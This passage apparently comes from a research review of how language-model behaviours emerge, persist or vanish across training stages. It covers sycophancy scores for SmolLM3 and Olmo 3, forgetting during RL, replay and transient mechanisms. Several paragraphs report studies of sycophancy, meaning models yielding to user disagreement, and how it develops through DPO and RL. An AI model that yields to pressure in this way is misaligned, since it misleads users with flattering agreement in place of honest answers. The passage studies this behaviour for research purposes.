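| Model | Base | Mid-training | SFT | Preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 24.5% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
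| Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | – | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |

SmolLM3's score fell 23 points between the base and final models, but the checkpoints show that it fell 41, rose 29 and then fell another 11. The base scores are less certain because base models produced more malformed answers, but this doesn't affect the rise, which occurred between mid-training and SFT.

A behaviour can recover without the old mechanism returning. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) recorded how much models yield to pressure and on which questions. They gave each model 240 short moral stories, supplied its first verdict themselves, and then had the user disagree. The Olmo 3 7B base model already yielded often, but the stories on which it yielded predicted almost nothing about where the final models would yield, beyond what their answers without pressure explained. Two models can therefore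 be about equally sycophantic for different reasons, or at least in different situations.

Huang and Cai also found patterns that neighbouring checkpoints shared during Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining but had largely disappeared before the base model was finished. Comparing the base and chat models can't reveal anything that vanished this early, because both models come later.

Persistence seems more common between the later stages of post-training. In the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 families, the DPO checkpoint predicted most of the final model's pattern of yielding. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's agreement with users more than doubled during DPO and then stayed level through RL. Yang and Zehr's team, using a different test, measured a rise of only 3 points during DPO. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) followed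 unintended behaviours that Tülu 3 models had learned from their SFT data. DPO and RL strengthened some and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them.

### Answers lost during reinforcement learning

During training, a model's answers to individual questions are much less stable than its average score. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), Li, Xu and colleagues saved eight checkpoints while training Qwen2.5 models and counted the questions that a model answered correctly at some checkpoint but wrongly at the last. The share of such questions ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%, depending on the model, training method and benchmark.

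The highest figures come from GPQA, a science test with four options per question, and may reflect guessing. A model that guessed at random at all eight checkpoints would get 90% of the questions right at least once (1 − 0.75⁸) and 25% right at the end, so it would appear to have "forgotten" 65%. MATH-500 is more informative because its problems are hard to guess. The 7B model trained with GRPO forgot 15.8% of them, though with only one answer per problem at each checkpoint, a tiny change in the weights can still flip a result.

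Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, sampled several answers per question and split the overall improvement into two parts:

net gain = attained gain − unrecovered loss

The attained gain is a model's best success rate on a question during training minus its starting rate, and the unrecovered loss is that best rate minus the final rate. If the success rate rises from 20% to 80% and then falls to 30%, the attained gain is 60 points, the unrecovered loss is 50 points, and the net gain is 10 points.

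For Qwen3-8B-Base on math, the attained gain averaged 28.2 points and the loss averaged 17.5. Picking the best of several noisy measurements inflates both numbers, and the loss can include abilities that the base model already had. But replay, which mixes earlier correct answers back into training, reduced the loss to 4.5 points. Noise should affect the runs with and without replay about equally, so most of the 17.5-point loss is probably real.

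The order of the training data contributes to these losses. Shen and colleagues collected successful answers from RL runs and used them for SFT, once in their original order and once shuffled. Training in the original order caused more loss in all six settings. For Llama 3.2 3B on coding, the loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling.

### What a vanished mechanism can leave behind

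A mechanism that is gone from the chat model may have shaped something that remains, and some of its components can survive inside another mechanism. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that the strategy that replaces in-context learning is a hybrid of recall and copying, and that the two strategies share sub-circuits.

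In these experiments, the lasting strategy helped the one that vanished, because in-context learning could emerge quickly only while the lasting strategy was slowly developing. Only suppressing a transient mechanism during training, as in the experiment on attention patterns for syntax, could show that a later mechanism needed it.

A preference that disappears from a model's average answers may still affect how it responds to instructions. In survey experiments by Liu and colleagues, models that had favoured one party before becoming neutral rarely switched sides when a prompt told them to, although differences in their training data may partly explain this.

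Losing an ability can also prevent further learning. If every sampled answer to a puzzle is wrong, the scores don't differ and GRPO gets no learning signal. This happened when Shen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Progress largely stopped within 150 steps, and the share of training puzzles that still produced a learning signal fell to zero. The final model solved 31.8% of the test puzzles whether it had one attempt or 64, so it solved each puzzle either every time or never.

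With replay, the same model reached 58.6%. Yet the unrecovered loss in the run without replay was only 0.2 points, because a puzzle that the model solves once in 64 attempts hardly affects the average. Losing that rare success still removes the only correct answer that RL could have reinforced. Comparing the two endpoints can't distinguish a puzzle lost this way from one the model never began to solve.
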